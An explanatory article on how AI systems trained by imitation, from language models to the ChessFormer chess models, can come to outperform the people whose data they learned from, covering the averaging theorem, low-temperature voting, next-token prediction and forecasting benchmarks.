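# How AI systems trained to imitate people come to outperform them

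## How imitation training works and what it would mean to exceed the people imitated

Imitation learning trains a computer system to do a task by having it copy recordings of people or other agents doing it. Its uses include a self-driving vehicle in the late 1980s, helicopter flight, robot control and video games. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training language models on human text also fits this description. The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour is recorded, and an imitator is a system trained only to match that behaviour.

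*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, says that an imitator is not, in general, designed to outperform its demonstrator, though some methods add machinery for doing so. The survey calls this a common point of confusion. AI systems that began as imitators now beat people at many things, but very few of them were trained by imitation alone. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe for a large language model: first prediction of human-written text, then fine-tuning on selected examples, then reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things out and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The later stages have recently begun to use as much computing as the first, or more. When a finished system outperforms people, it therefore takes some work to tell which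 stage is responsible, and the first step is to establish what imitation can do by itself.

### From recordings to probabilities

The training data is a long list of pairs, each containing a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or fragment of a word. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation.

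Suppose the recordings show 100 drivers arriving at the same crossroads, of whom 80 turned right and 20 turned left. No single record contains a probability; each one holds just "right" or "left". The probabilities emerge because training adjusts the policy to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over the recorded actions, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the demonstrator took. If p(y) is the share of action y in the data and q(y) is the policy's probability for it, then

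loss = − Σ p(y) ln q(y).

A policy that gives "right" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at this crossroads. Raising the probability to 0.99 increases the loss to 0.93, because the policy then gives a probability of only 0.01 to the left turn that 20 drivers made. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the probability is exactly 0.8, the share of drivers who turned right. For any data, the loss is lowest when p and q agree, because it is the sum of a constant that depends only on the data and a measure of the mismatch between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only when the two agree.

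The formula has no term for whether turning right was correct. Foster and colleagues make the same point formally. In their setup, the demonstrator need not be good at the task, and the learner aims only to score close to the demonstrator on a reward it never observes.

Imitating a demonstrator closely is harder when a task has many steps. A small early mistake can lead the imitator into situations that the recordings hardly cover, where it makes another. The older analysis implied that a task ten times as long might need a hundred times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues proved that with cross-entropy training ten times as many are enough, provided that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and the model uses one set of parameters for every step. If the total score also has a fixed maximum regardless of the task's length, the number of demonstrations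 needed does not grow with length.

A trained policy chooses each action at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities before the draw. The computer raises each one to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged, so the imitator turns right 80% of the time. At 0.5 it turns right about 94% of the time, and near 0 it almost always takes its most probable action.

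### The averaging argument for a ceiling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the intuition that a copy cannot beat its original into a short theorem, before going on to describe a chess model that gets past it. They assume k demonstrators who all face the same situations. For each situation x, chance picks one of them, with equal odds, and demonstrator i gives response y with probability fᵢ(y|x). With unlimited data, and a model flexible enough to represent any probabilities at all, minimising the cross-entropy loss yields exactly the demonstrators' average:

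f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

Now let each response earn some reward, and write R(f) for the expected reward of a policy f over the test situations. R(f) is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the probabilities averages the rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ the largest of the R(fᵢ).

An average cannot exceed its largest member, which completes the proof. It also follows that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 scores exactly what its demonstrators score on average, so it falls short of the best of them unless they are all equally good.

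Zhang and colleagues illustrate both the theorem and its weakness with a toy case in which two demonstrators each choose the wrong action most of the time, on opposite sides of the right one. For example, the first might go left 60% of the time and take the correct middle path 40% of the time, while the second goes right 60% of the time and takes the middle 40%. An imitator trained on both learns their average, which is 30% left, 40% middle and 30% right. Sampled at temperature 1, it takes the middle path 40% of the time, just as they do, but near temperature 0 it takes the middle path every time.

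The proof treats a task as one situation and one response, but it extends to long tasks if the imitator can use the whole history. Suppose each recorded game comes from a single demonstrator, picked at random, who plays it from start to finish. The imitator's probability for any complete game is then the average of the demonstrators' probabilities for it, and the same three-line proof holds with "game" in place of "response". An imitator that can use only the current position may in effect switch from one demonstrator to another partway through a game, and then the proof no longer applies.

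The theorem has some experimental support. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text from simulated experts. Each expert knew a set share of a collection of invented facts and made random errors about the rest. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that share.

The assumptions are where the argument gives way. Real systems depart from every one of these:

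- The temperature is 1. At lower settings the most common choice crowds out the rest, which helps whenever errors scatter and correct answers coincide.
- All demonstrators face the same situations equally often. In real text, lawyers write about law more than chemists do, so an imitator's "average" on a legal question already leans towards people who know the answer.
- Every test situation also turns up in training. Where it does not, the outcome depends on how the model generalises, and it may put together pieces that no single demonstrator had.
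- Each demonstration counts the same. A designer who knows which attempts went well can give them more weight.
- The first sample is the final answer. Drawing many samples and keeping the best, or searching ahead before acting, brings in information about the score that the cross-entropy loss never used.
- Training ends with imitation of people. Reinforcement learning carries on from there, and some systems go on to train on their own output.
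- The score is an average over the actions drawn. If the score instead grades the probabilities themselves, as it does in text prediction, the averaging step fails, and a blend of several forecasters can beat each one of them.

The assumption of a perfect fit also matters, but its effect is less predictable, because a model with too little data or capacity can end up above or below the average.

### Four things "exceed" can mean

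Claims that a model has surpassed humans often leave out which humans. Suppose a lawyer, a chemist, and a generalist each take a test in law and a test in chemistry. The lawyer scores 90 in law and 20 in chemistry, the chemist scores 30 and 90, and the generalist scores 60 and 70.

The average demonstrator scores 60 over the two tests, and so would a perfect imitator at temperature 1. The best single demonstrator is the generalist, with 65. Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" to mean beating the best single demonstrator, which a system that scores 75 in both subjects does by 10 points. That system would still lose to the lawyer on law and to the chemist on chemistry. To beat the best person at each task, it would need more than 90 in both. A system can get most of the way from 65 to 90 using only answers that somebody already knew. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that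 discusses cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence. No one person does that, although each topic has someone who can discuss it as well as the chatbot.

The most demanding sense of exceeding people is doing something they could not do at all. This is hard to define, since people with enough time might eventually manage almost anything, if only by building a machine to do it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the people's numbers, time and technology. To meet their bar for superintelligence, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

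Evidence for the weaker senses is not evidence for this one. Zhang and colleagues say that averaging out errors gives no sign that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Genewein and colleagues discuss a broader limit, the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. It holds that a system trained mainly on human writing may be confined to human concepts. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on just as much text, all of it from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but it is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment.

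### Capability ceilings and likelihood limits

All four senses concern how well a system performs, and a cap on performance is a capability ceiling. A likelihood limit instead restricts how far a system's behaviour moves from what people would do. It caps how much more probable any behaviour can become than it was under the base policy, which is the imitator that selection, search or reinforcement learning starts from.

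The basic measure is the density ratio: the probability of an output under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. Suppose the base policy answers a complaint with an apology 90% of the time and a refund 10% of the time, and further training moves this to 50% each. The density ratio is 5 for the refund and about 0.56 for the apology. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses such ratios into one number by averaging their logarithms over the outputs of the new policy:

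KL = 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln 0.56 ≈ 0.51 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37, so the order matters. The mismatch term in the cross-entropy loss is also a KL divergence, with the average taken over the human data.

Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a rare output becomes far more probable. If the base policy produces some harmful output once in a million times and the new policy produces it once in a hundred, the density ratio for that output is 10,000. Yet the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than in the harmless case of the refunds. A cap on the density ratio is stricter, because it also limits the KL divergence. If no output becomes more than M times as probable, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln M.

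A system can exceed a capability ceiling while staying within a likelihood limit. The imitator of the two wayward demonstrators took the middle path 40% of the time. A policy that always takes that path beats both demonstrators by a wide margin, yet no action is more than 2.5 times as probable as it was under the imitator. A system can also exceed a likelihood limit without becoming more capable. If the imitator assigned a particular string of gibberish a probability of one in a billion, a policy that always prints that string has a density ratio of a billion but does nothing useful.

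*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a learner that deliberately underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. If its estimates for the two available actions are 0.6 and 0.25, it asks 15% of the time. These requests become rare as data accumulate. The main theorem shows that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is bounded with the imitator in charge. This holds even in a world that never resets after a mistake. The guarantee covers dangerous events but not the imitator's skill.

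The reference point in that theorem is the demonstrator. For selection, search and reinforcement learning, it is the base policy, which is only an approximation of people, fitted to finite data. Suppose the base policy assigns a probability of one in a thousand to something a person would do once in a million times. A tenfold likelihood limit then allows the new system to do it once in a hundred times, so staying close to the base policy does not guarantee staying close to people.

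## Language models that predict text better than people do

The averaging argument is about how good a policy's sampled actions are. A language model is instead trained on the probabilities it assigns to text, and the lowest possible loss does not depend on how well people can predict text. A model that already predicts text as well as any human reader can therefore still lower its loss.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. His blog post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), named after OpenAI's GPT language models, uses this point to dispute the view that a model trained on human text has no reason to become smarter than the people who wrote it.

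The clearest example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author picks 101 and 103, multiplies them and writes "10403, 101, 103". A predictor reading from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes have six digits, a predictor that can only guess among all 68,906 of them incurs a loss of about 11 nats on the first factor, while one that can factor incurs none. The loss therefore rewards learning to factor, even though the author never factored anything. Yudkowsky does not expect language models to manage this for large primes. The example shows only that the training objective can reward ability beyond the author's.

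Ordinary text, too, is often harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports measurements that the author only had to copy down, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives an example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of doctors who do not understand a new disease but write case histories of patients who have it. The doctors write "fever" after "cough" because the patient developed a fever. A model that reliably predicts which patients will develop a fever needs something like a theory of the disease. People also make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a good deal of knowledge about the person and the subject.

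The pseudonymous writer janus made the related claim that what a model can learn from a dataset is limited by the structure that all the records imply together, rather than by the best performance in the data, although extracting that structure may be hard. For example, centuries of planetary positions, recorded by observers who believed that everything circled the Earth, together imply the planets' orbits around the Sun.

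### What the critics dispute

Most of the criticism concerns a stronger claim in the same post. Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human, and infers that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Commenters objected that the task of being a human has no upper limit either. According to predictive coding, a prominent theory in neuroscience, the brain learns by predicting sensory input, and doing that perfectly would also take unlimited intelligence. Yudkowsky seems to be comparing perfect performance on one task with ordinary performance on the other. In the replies he defends a narrower claim, that human-level ability is not enough to do everything the loss rewards. This claim is true, and it is enough for the argument against a ceiling.

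The blogger Scott Alexander uses the parallel with the brain differently in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution and sensory prediction shaped the brain, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction or the next sensation. Similarly, we can infer little about how a model works inside from the fact that it learned by predicting tokens (the words or word fragments it outputs one at a time). Alexander was replying to people who dismiss language models as mere predictors, but his argument also counts against the title of Yudkowsky's post. One reviewer of that post complained that Yudkowsky establishes what the training task is and then draws a conclusion about what the trained model is.

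A second objection is that a loss can reward an ability that no actual model acquires. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a clear but artificial example. Several paths lead outwards from a central point, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal. The easy solution is to start from the goal and trace the path back. In training, however, the model predicts each step with the correct earlier steps in view. Once it can see the first step, it can get every later one by looking up which point comes next, without planning. Learning the later steps this way no longer gives the model the help it needs to learn the first, which is the only one that requires looking ahead. Two quite different kinds of neural network failed at this task, even on new examples of the same type they had trained on. Training the model to predict several tokens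 at once fixed the problem in some settings.

Critics also point out that a language model reads its own output, so early mistakes lead to later ones, as in other long imitation tasks. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing an error. A chess commentary that wrongly reports the capture of a queen will go on to analyse the wrong position. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this is a failure of execution. The calculation assumes that the model predicts well at every step, in which case a procedure that checks for errors and backtracks may recover the right answer. It also assumes that there is only one acceptable answer and that the model can't recover from a slip. The objection therefore limits what a model can do in one uninterrupted pass, but doesn't contradict the claim that it predicts text better than people do.

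### People against models at guessing the next token

By 2022 even small language models were better than people at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess passages of web text one token at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got 56% on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

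Some of this gap may arise because the text is split into tokens, which can be fragments of words, and people do not normally think in fragments. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. They could not tell how much of the narrowing came from removing fragments, because the filter also tends to remove rare names, and models may know much better than people how common those names are.

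Language models are trained to assign a probability to every possible next token, so a second experiment compared probabilities instead of single guesses. The usual measure is perplexity, which converts cross-entropy loss into a number of equally likely options. A perplexity of 20 means the same loss as a blind choice among 20 tokens. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so the experiment worked them out from comparisons. A player saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by the small model GPT-2-small, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Suppose a player's probability for the real token is 0.25. If every token's probability, including the real one's, is divided by 0.25, the resulting ratios add up to 4, and dividing 1 by that sum gives back 0.25. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a sample of tokens,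 giving more weight to those that GPT-2-small rarely generates.

The 54 players scored worse than GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is weaker evidence than the guessing game because it rests on 1,640 comparisons over 120 passages and assumes that all players had the same probabilities in mind. Players could also choose from only eleven settings between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. A person who knows a language well but is bad at stating probabilities would score poorly.

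People write more coherently than GPT-2-small even though they are worse at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them. A predictor also benefits from knowing details that have nothing to do with coherence, such as how often a particular surname appears on web pages.

Research on reading suggests that people and language models predict text differently. People tend to read unexpected words more slowly, so a model's word probabilities may help predict reading times. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the best predictions come from models that behave like simple counts of short word sequences. Another paper gives its recommendation in its title: *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025).

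### Inference from text

Models could still beat people at next-token prediction mostly by being better at predicting surnames and punctuation. Yudkowsky's examples require more, because the predictor has to work out from a text how an experiment ended, what happened next in the news, or who was writing. Researchers have since tested models on all three. The models had usually been trained further after learning to predict text, and some had tools, so the tests measure what systems built on predictors can do, not prediction alone.

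*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is the broadest early test of predicting results sections. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond under each condition and used the difference between conditions as its prediction. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, which was at least as good as human forecasters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, but low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups.

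*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on a harder task, forecasting the results of economics trials. Vivalt gave the models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies, and compared their forecasts with results first released after the models' training data ended. The models had no web access. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the median error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect found in the other papers. The models' stated ranges of uncertainty were about right, and tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict. Vivalt did not test human forecasters on these questions, so the comparison shows only that the model beat a simple average.

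*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) directly compares an AI system with human specialists at judging which of two competing AI research ideas did better in experiments. The system, a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training and a tool for finding older papers, was right on 29 of 45 pairs (64.4%). Majority votes among groups of five specialists, drawn from 25 in all, were right on 22 (48.9%), no better than chance. The best specialist on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have brought the human score to 27. The result is encouraging for the system, but its lead is only a handful of pairs.

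Models have no clear lead in the natural sciences, at least on the latest test that includes people. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts working in their own subfields scored about 20%. The experts were far better at judging when an answer could be trusted. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they judged impossible to predict without running the experiment to about 80% on those they judged most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. The strongest models of late 2026 are several releases ahead of the ones tested, and Vivalt's findings on uncertainty suggest that this weakness is not permanent, although the questions were very different. People also stayed ahead in *Edustories* (2026),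 where the task was to predict how real classroom cases turned out. Human experts scored between 57% and 64%, and the models between 46% and 58%.

The evidence is most contested for news. ForecastBench compares forecasts of future events with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. These systems search the web, and the top one combines forecasts from several models. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (2026), objects that the superforecasters made their predictions two years earlier and on different questions. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less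 reliable with time. Competitions in which people and machines answer the same questions avoid this problem. In one with about fifty questions, described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), humans came first and second and an AI system came third. Overall, the best AI systems appear to be close to parity with the best human forecasters.

Identifying authors is the task closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote about a predictor that works out exactly who is talking. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, showed 20 researchers the titles and abstracts of papers, each with five possible authors from the same field. The researchers picked the right author 11% of the time, and the model Qwen2.5-72B did so 42% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the human figure is a poor baseline. The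 model's margin over chance is better evidence, and it shows that the abstracts contain information about who wrote them and that the model can use some of it.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave AI agents with web access the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, after removing names and other direct identifiers. The agents identified 226 of the users, or 67%, and nine in ten of the names they offered were right. These users had linked to their real identities on their forum profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The agents cost between one and four dollars per profile. A skilled investigator would recognise the same clues but might need hours, and Lermen and colleagues do not present the agents' skill as superhuman.

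These tests support the view that models trained to predict text can learn to make inferences as well as specialists in some fields, or better. None of the tests involves a task nearly as hard as factoring the product of two large primes, which people cannot do at all.

### Why a strong predictor can write mediocre text

Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing a particular person. If she knows which mistakes that person would make, she will make them on stage, and they won't show the audience how error-prone she is herself. Likewise, a perfect predictor given the opening of a mediocre essay will write a mediocre continuation.

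The earlier result about perfect imitators at temperature 1 also applies to whole texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan explain that a model that gets every next-token probability right produces each text exactly as often as it occurs in the data, including wrong answers to questions the model could have answered correctly.

Drawing a model's answers at random from its probabilities can hide its predictive skill, even when the model isn't imitating a weak character. Suppose the description of a trial justifies a 70% probability of success. A forecaster who always bets on the likelier outcome in trials like this will be right 70% of the time. A model that draws its answer at random will write "success" 70% of the time and "failure" 30% of the time, so it will be right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Anyone who reads the model's probabilities directly can still get the better forecast.

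The list of primes shows that plain sampling can also display superhuman skill. If the prompt is a product, the text that normally follows is its factors, so a perfect predictor would print them. The averaging theorem still holds, because the page's author knew the factors before writing the product and so also gets every answer right. Plain sampling cannot beat the recorded text on average, but that text may draw on things its author knew and the prompt leaves out. When the prompt contains everything the author had to work with, as in an exam question, the model's answers are no better on average than the answers people gave.

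Prompting can change which people a model imitates. A heading such as "Answer key" makes correct answers more likely than "Homework, second draft" does, because of who usually writes under each. But a prompt can only elicit text that the model's training gives it some basis to predict. In human writing, the words "I have proved the Riemann hypothesis" have mostly preceded faulty proofs, so an accurate predictor of that writing would produce another faulty proof.

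Prompting can also raise the probability of a kind of text only by a limited factor. If an opening occurs in one document out of a thousand, using it as a prompt can make any kind of text at most a thousand times as common as it is across all documents. Otherwise, the documents with that opening would contain more of that text than exists in total. Real prompts can be long and unusual, so this limit is often too loose to matter. A stricter limit applies once the prompt is fixed. Plain sampling follows the base policy's probabilities exactly, so the density ratio, which is a text's sampling probability divided by its probability under the base policy, is always 1.

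Further training can draw out much more skill than prompting does. Before this training, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% on the full set of research-idea pairs that Wen and colleagues built, even with the best of ten prompts and the tool for finding papers. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, it got 77%. The same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which suggests that GPT-4.1 already had most of what it needed. Part of the improvement may be in consistency, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted contradictory answers as wrong. Size alone does not bring out the skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models with only 8 billion parameters were trained on a similar task and then outperformed far stronger general-purpose models on it.

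These experiments cannot fully distinguish drawing out an existing skill from teaching a new one, because the 6,000 results used in training could also have taught the model something new. Training on human ratings is a clearer case of selection. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on janus's ideas discusses the suggestion that ChatGPT is still a text predictor, which ratings have trained to play one character, a helpful and honest assistant. Reinforcement learning on checked answers goes further, because it rewards correct answers whether or not any person would have written them.

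## A chess model that beat the players it was trained on

Lowering the sampling temperature takes no further training, and it can be enough to make an imitator better than every one of its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues, whose averaging theorem rules this out at temperature 1, demonstrated it with ChessFormer, a set of three small language models trained on records of online chess games. (The system in *Chessformer*, a 2026 paper by another team, is a different one.)

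### The experiment

The games came from Lichess, a free chess site where the average player has a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues started with roughly a billion games played between January and October 2023 and kept only those of players rated below 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in lines of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". The researchers didn't give the models a board, the rules of chess or the players' ratings.

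On rating scales of this kind, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, and one rated 500 points above, about 95%. To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish, a strong chess program that can also play at weaker levels. They first had Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5 play several hundred games on Lichess against Maia bots, which imitate human players of particular ratings. These games gave the three levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer model then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

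At a temperature of 0.001, where a model in practice always plays its most probable move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did no better than its cap. The first two exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts.

These ratings are less precise than they look. All three Stockfish levels are stronger than the models, and a player rated 1500 would expect to score only about 12% against level 3 and 2% against level 5, so most of the information comes from the 100 games against level 1. The ratings also come from games between programs, so they may not carry over to games against people. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes a chess network that earned a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 in a tournament of chess programs.

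ChessFormer's ratings may instead be too high. Zhang and colleagues say their main inspiration was the weakest Maia bot, which was trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently performed at around 1500. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, by a different team (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), reports that Maia performed at only 1251 against people rated about 1100. If ChessFormer's ratings were also 250 points too high, the model capped at 1000 would still have outperformed the players it was trained on, but the one capped at 1300 would not.

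### Low temperature as a vote

A perfect imitator averages its demonstrators, so the probability it gives a move is like that move's share of their votes. Near temperature 0, the imitator always plays the move with the largest share. In a blog post, Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner playing in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players who all shout their recommended moves. By always playing the loudest recommendation, the beginner avoids the audience's scattered blunders. The researchers call this a majority vote, although the winning move may have much less than half of the votes.

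Suppose that each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of twelve inferior moves, each 5% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the squared probabilities are 0.16 for the best move and 0.0025 for each of the others, so the imitator finds the best move 84% of the time. The rate rises to 99.7% at temperature 0.25 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. This happens because no single mistake is as common as the best move.

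Zhang and colleagues generalize this with two results. In Proposition 2, they show that always taking the most probable action beats the best demonstrator if and only if sampling at every temperature below some threshold does too. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of every action except the most probable one approaches 0, so the expected reward approaches that of always taking the most probable action. If that reward is higher than the best demonstrator's, the imitator must outperform the demonstrator at some temperature above 0.

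Proposition 3 shows that the vote also works across a single demonstrator's own choices. This demonstrator picks at random with probability ρ and otherwise picks the best action. If there are n actions and only one is best, the demonstrator takes each of the others with probability ρ/n and the best one with probability ρ/n + (1 − ρ), so the best action is the most likely unless ρ is 1. With 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.9, this player finds the best move only 13% of the time, but a perfect imitator near temperature 0 finds it almost every time.

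A model needs to learn from many people to outperform them when each person consistently repeats their own mistakes. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, simulated experts held fixed false beliefs about invented facts. A model trained on only one of these experts would learn that expert's false beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. About 20 experts knew any given fact, and the other 80 held a variety of false beliefs about it, so the correct answer was usually the most common one.

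In chess, the vote is mostly hypothetical because nearly every position after about move 15 is new. With no recorded moves to count, the model has to estimate what its players would have done. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that it can generalise in this way. When they mapped the model's internal representations of games, positions where the outcome was already decided appeared separately from openings that were still even. This evidence is only suggestive, because the map does not show that the model's estimates of the players' moves are accurate.

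### Where the improvement comes from

A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If ChessFormer improves by removing blunders, lowering the temperature should help a lot in a few positions and hardly at all in the rest.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 moves from the model in the same position at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one. The average was 37.8% for the sampled moves and about 40% for the moves played, a gain of 2.15 percentage points. The gain came mostly from relatively few positions, some of which improved by more than 5 points. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned a black rook to the queen, and Black loses heavily unless the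 rook moves to one square. As the temperature falls, the model converges on that move.

An average gain of about two points per move can produce such a large rise in rating because it adds up over a game. These games lasted about 38 moves on average, so the model had many chances to avoid a losing mistake.

The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move more often, 29.6% of the time compared with 22.6% at temperature 1. But the vote only raised its play from weak to average. The model still differed from Stockfish on about seven moves in ten, and its average chance of winning stayed below 50% even against level 1.

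### When players make the same mistake

Suppose one of the twelve inferior moves in the example is tempting. Players choose it 45% of the time, play the best move 40% of the time and spread the remaining 15% across the other eleven moves. At temperature 1, the imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this slightly, to 44%, because the scattered mistakes disappear first. At 0.25 it falls to 38%. Near 0, the imitator plays the tempting move almost every time the position comes up, so an opponent who discovers the mistake can exploit it repeatedly.

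*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that this harm is limited. When each question has one correct answer, always giving the most probable answer at most doubles the error rate of sampling. If the most probable answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so sampling would also be wrong at least half the time on that question. The possible benefit is much larger, since a vote can remove errors entirely. The bound is weaker when several answers are acceptable, as is common in chess, and it doesn't account for how serious each error is.

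Human chess players make both kinds of mistake. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* had already compared playing the weakest Maia to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. But the paper also reported that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. A vote would probably keep the blunders that Maia predicts. In the other cases, Maia predicted a different move, so a vote would at least have avoided that particular blunder.

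Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found many more shared mistakes using Maia-2, a later model that predicts human moves at a chosen rating. They collected over a million positions in which the model's top prediction is a blunder for the weakest players but the best move for stronger players. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Where Maia-2's predictions are accurate, a vote among the weakest players would choose the blunder. Jiao and colleagues selected the positions for this pattern, so the total doesn't show how often such positions arise in ordinary games.

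They also found that the model's internal representations of the board contain almost the same information about threats and other chess concepts at every rating setting. Retraining only its final layer to choose the best move raised accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8% in these positions. So a model can imitate a blunder while representing much of the information needed to avoid it. Maia-2 also trained on stronger players' games, though, so this may not be true of a model trained only on weak players' games.

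Even much stronger networks sometimes rank a better move below their top choice. Miłosz and colleagues studied a network trained to imitate the results of a chess program's search. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the solution was its second choice. Lowering the temperature makes the network less likely to pick its second choice, so doing better on these puzzles requires information from another source.

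The distinction between scattered and shared errors also matters outside chess. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates how wrong labels affect a model that learns to choose among options after reading a message. With 3.5% of the training labels wrong, accuracy dropped by about 0.1 points if the errors were spread evenly over the options, and 1.3 points if they were between easily confused options. Abreu and colleagues note that people who lack expertise often share misconceptions, so a vote among them may not help.

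### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, so removing the mistakes leaves 1500-level play. Players rated 1500 make more similar mistakes, so they don't resemble 2000-rated players who make random ones.

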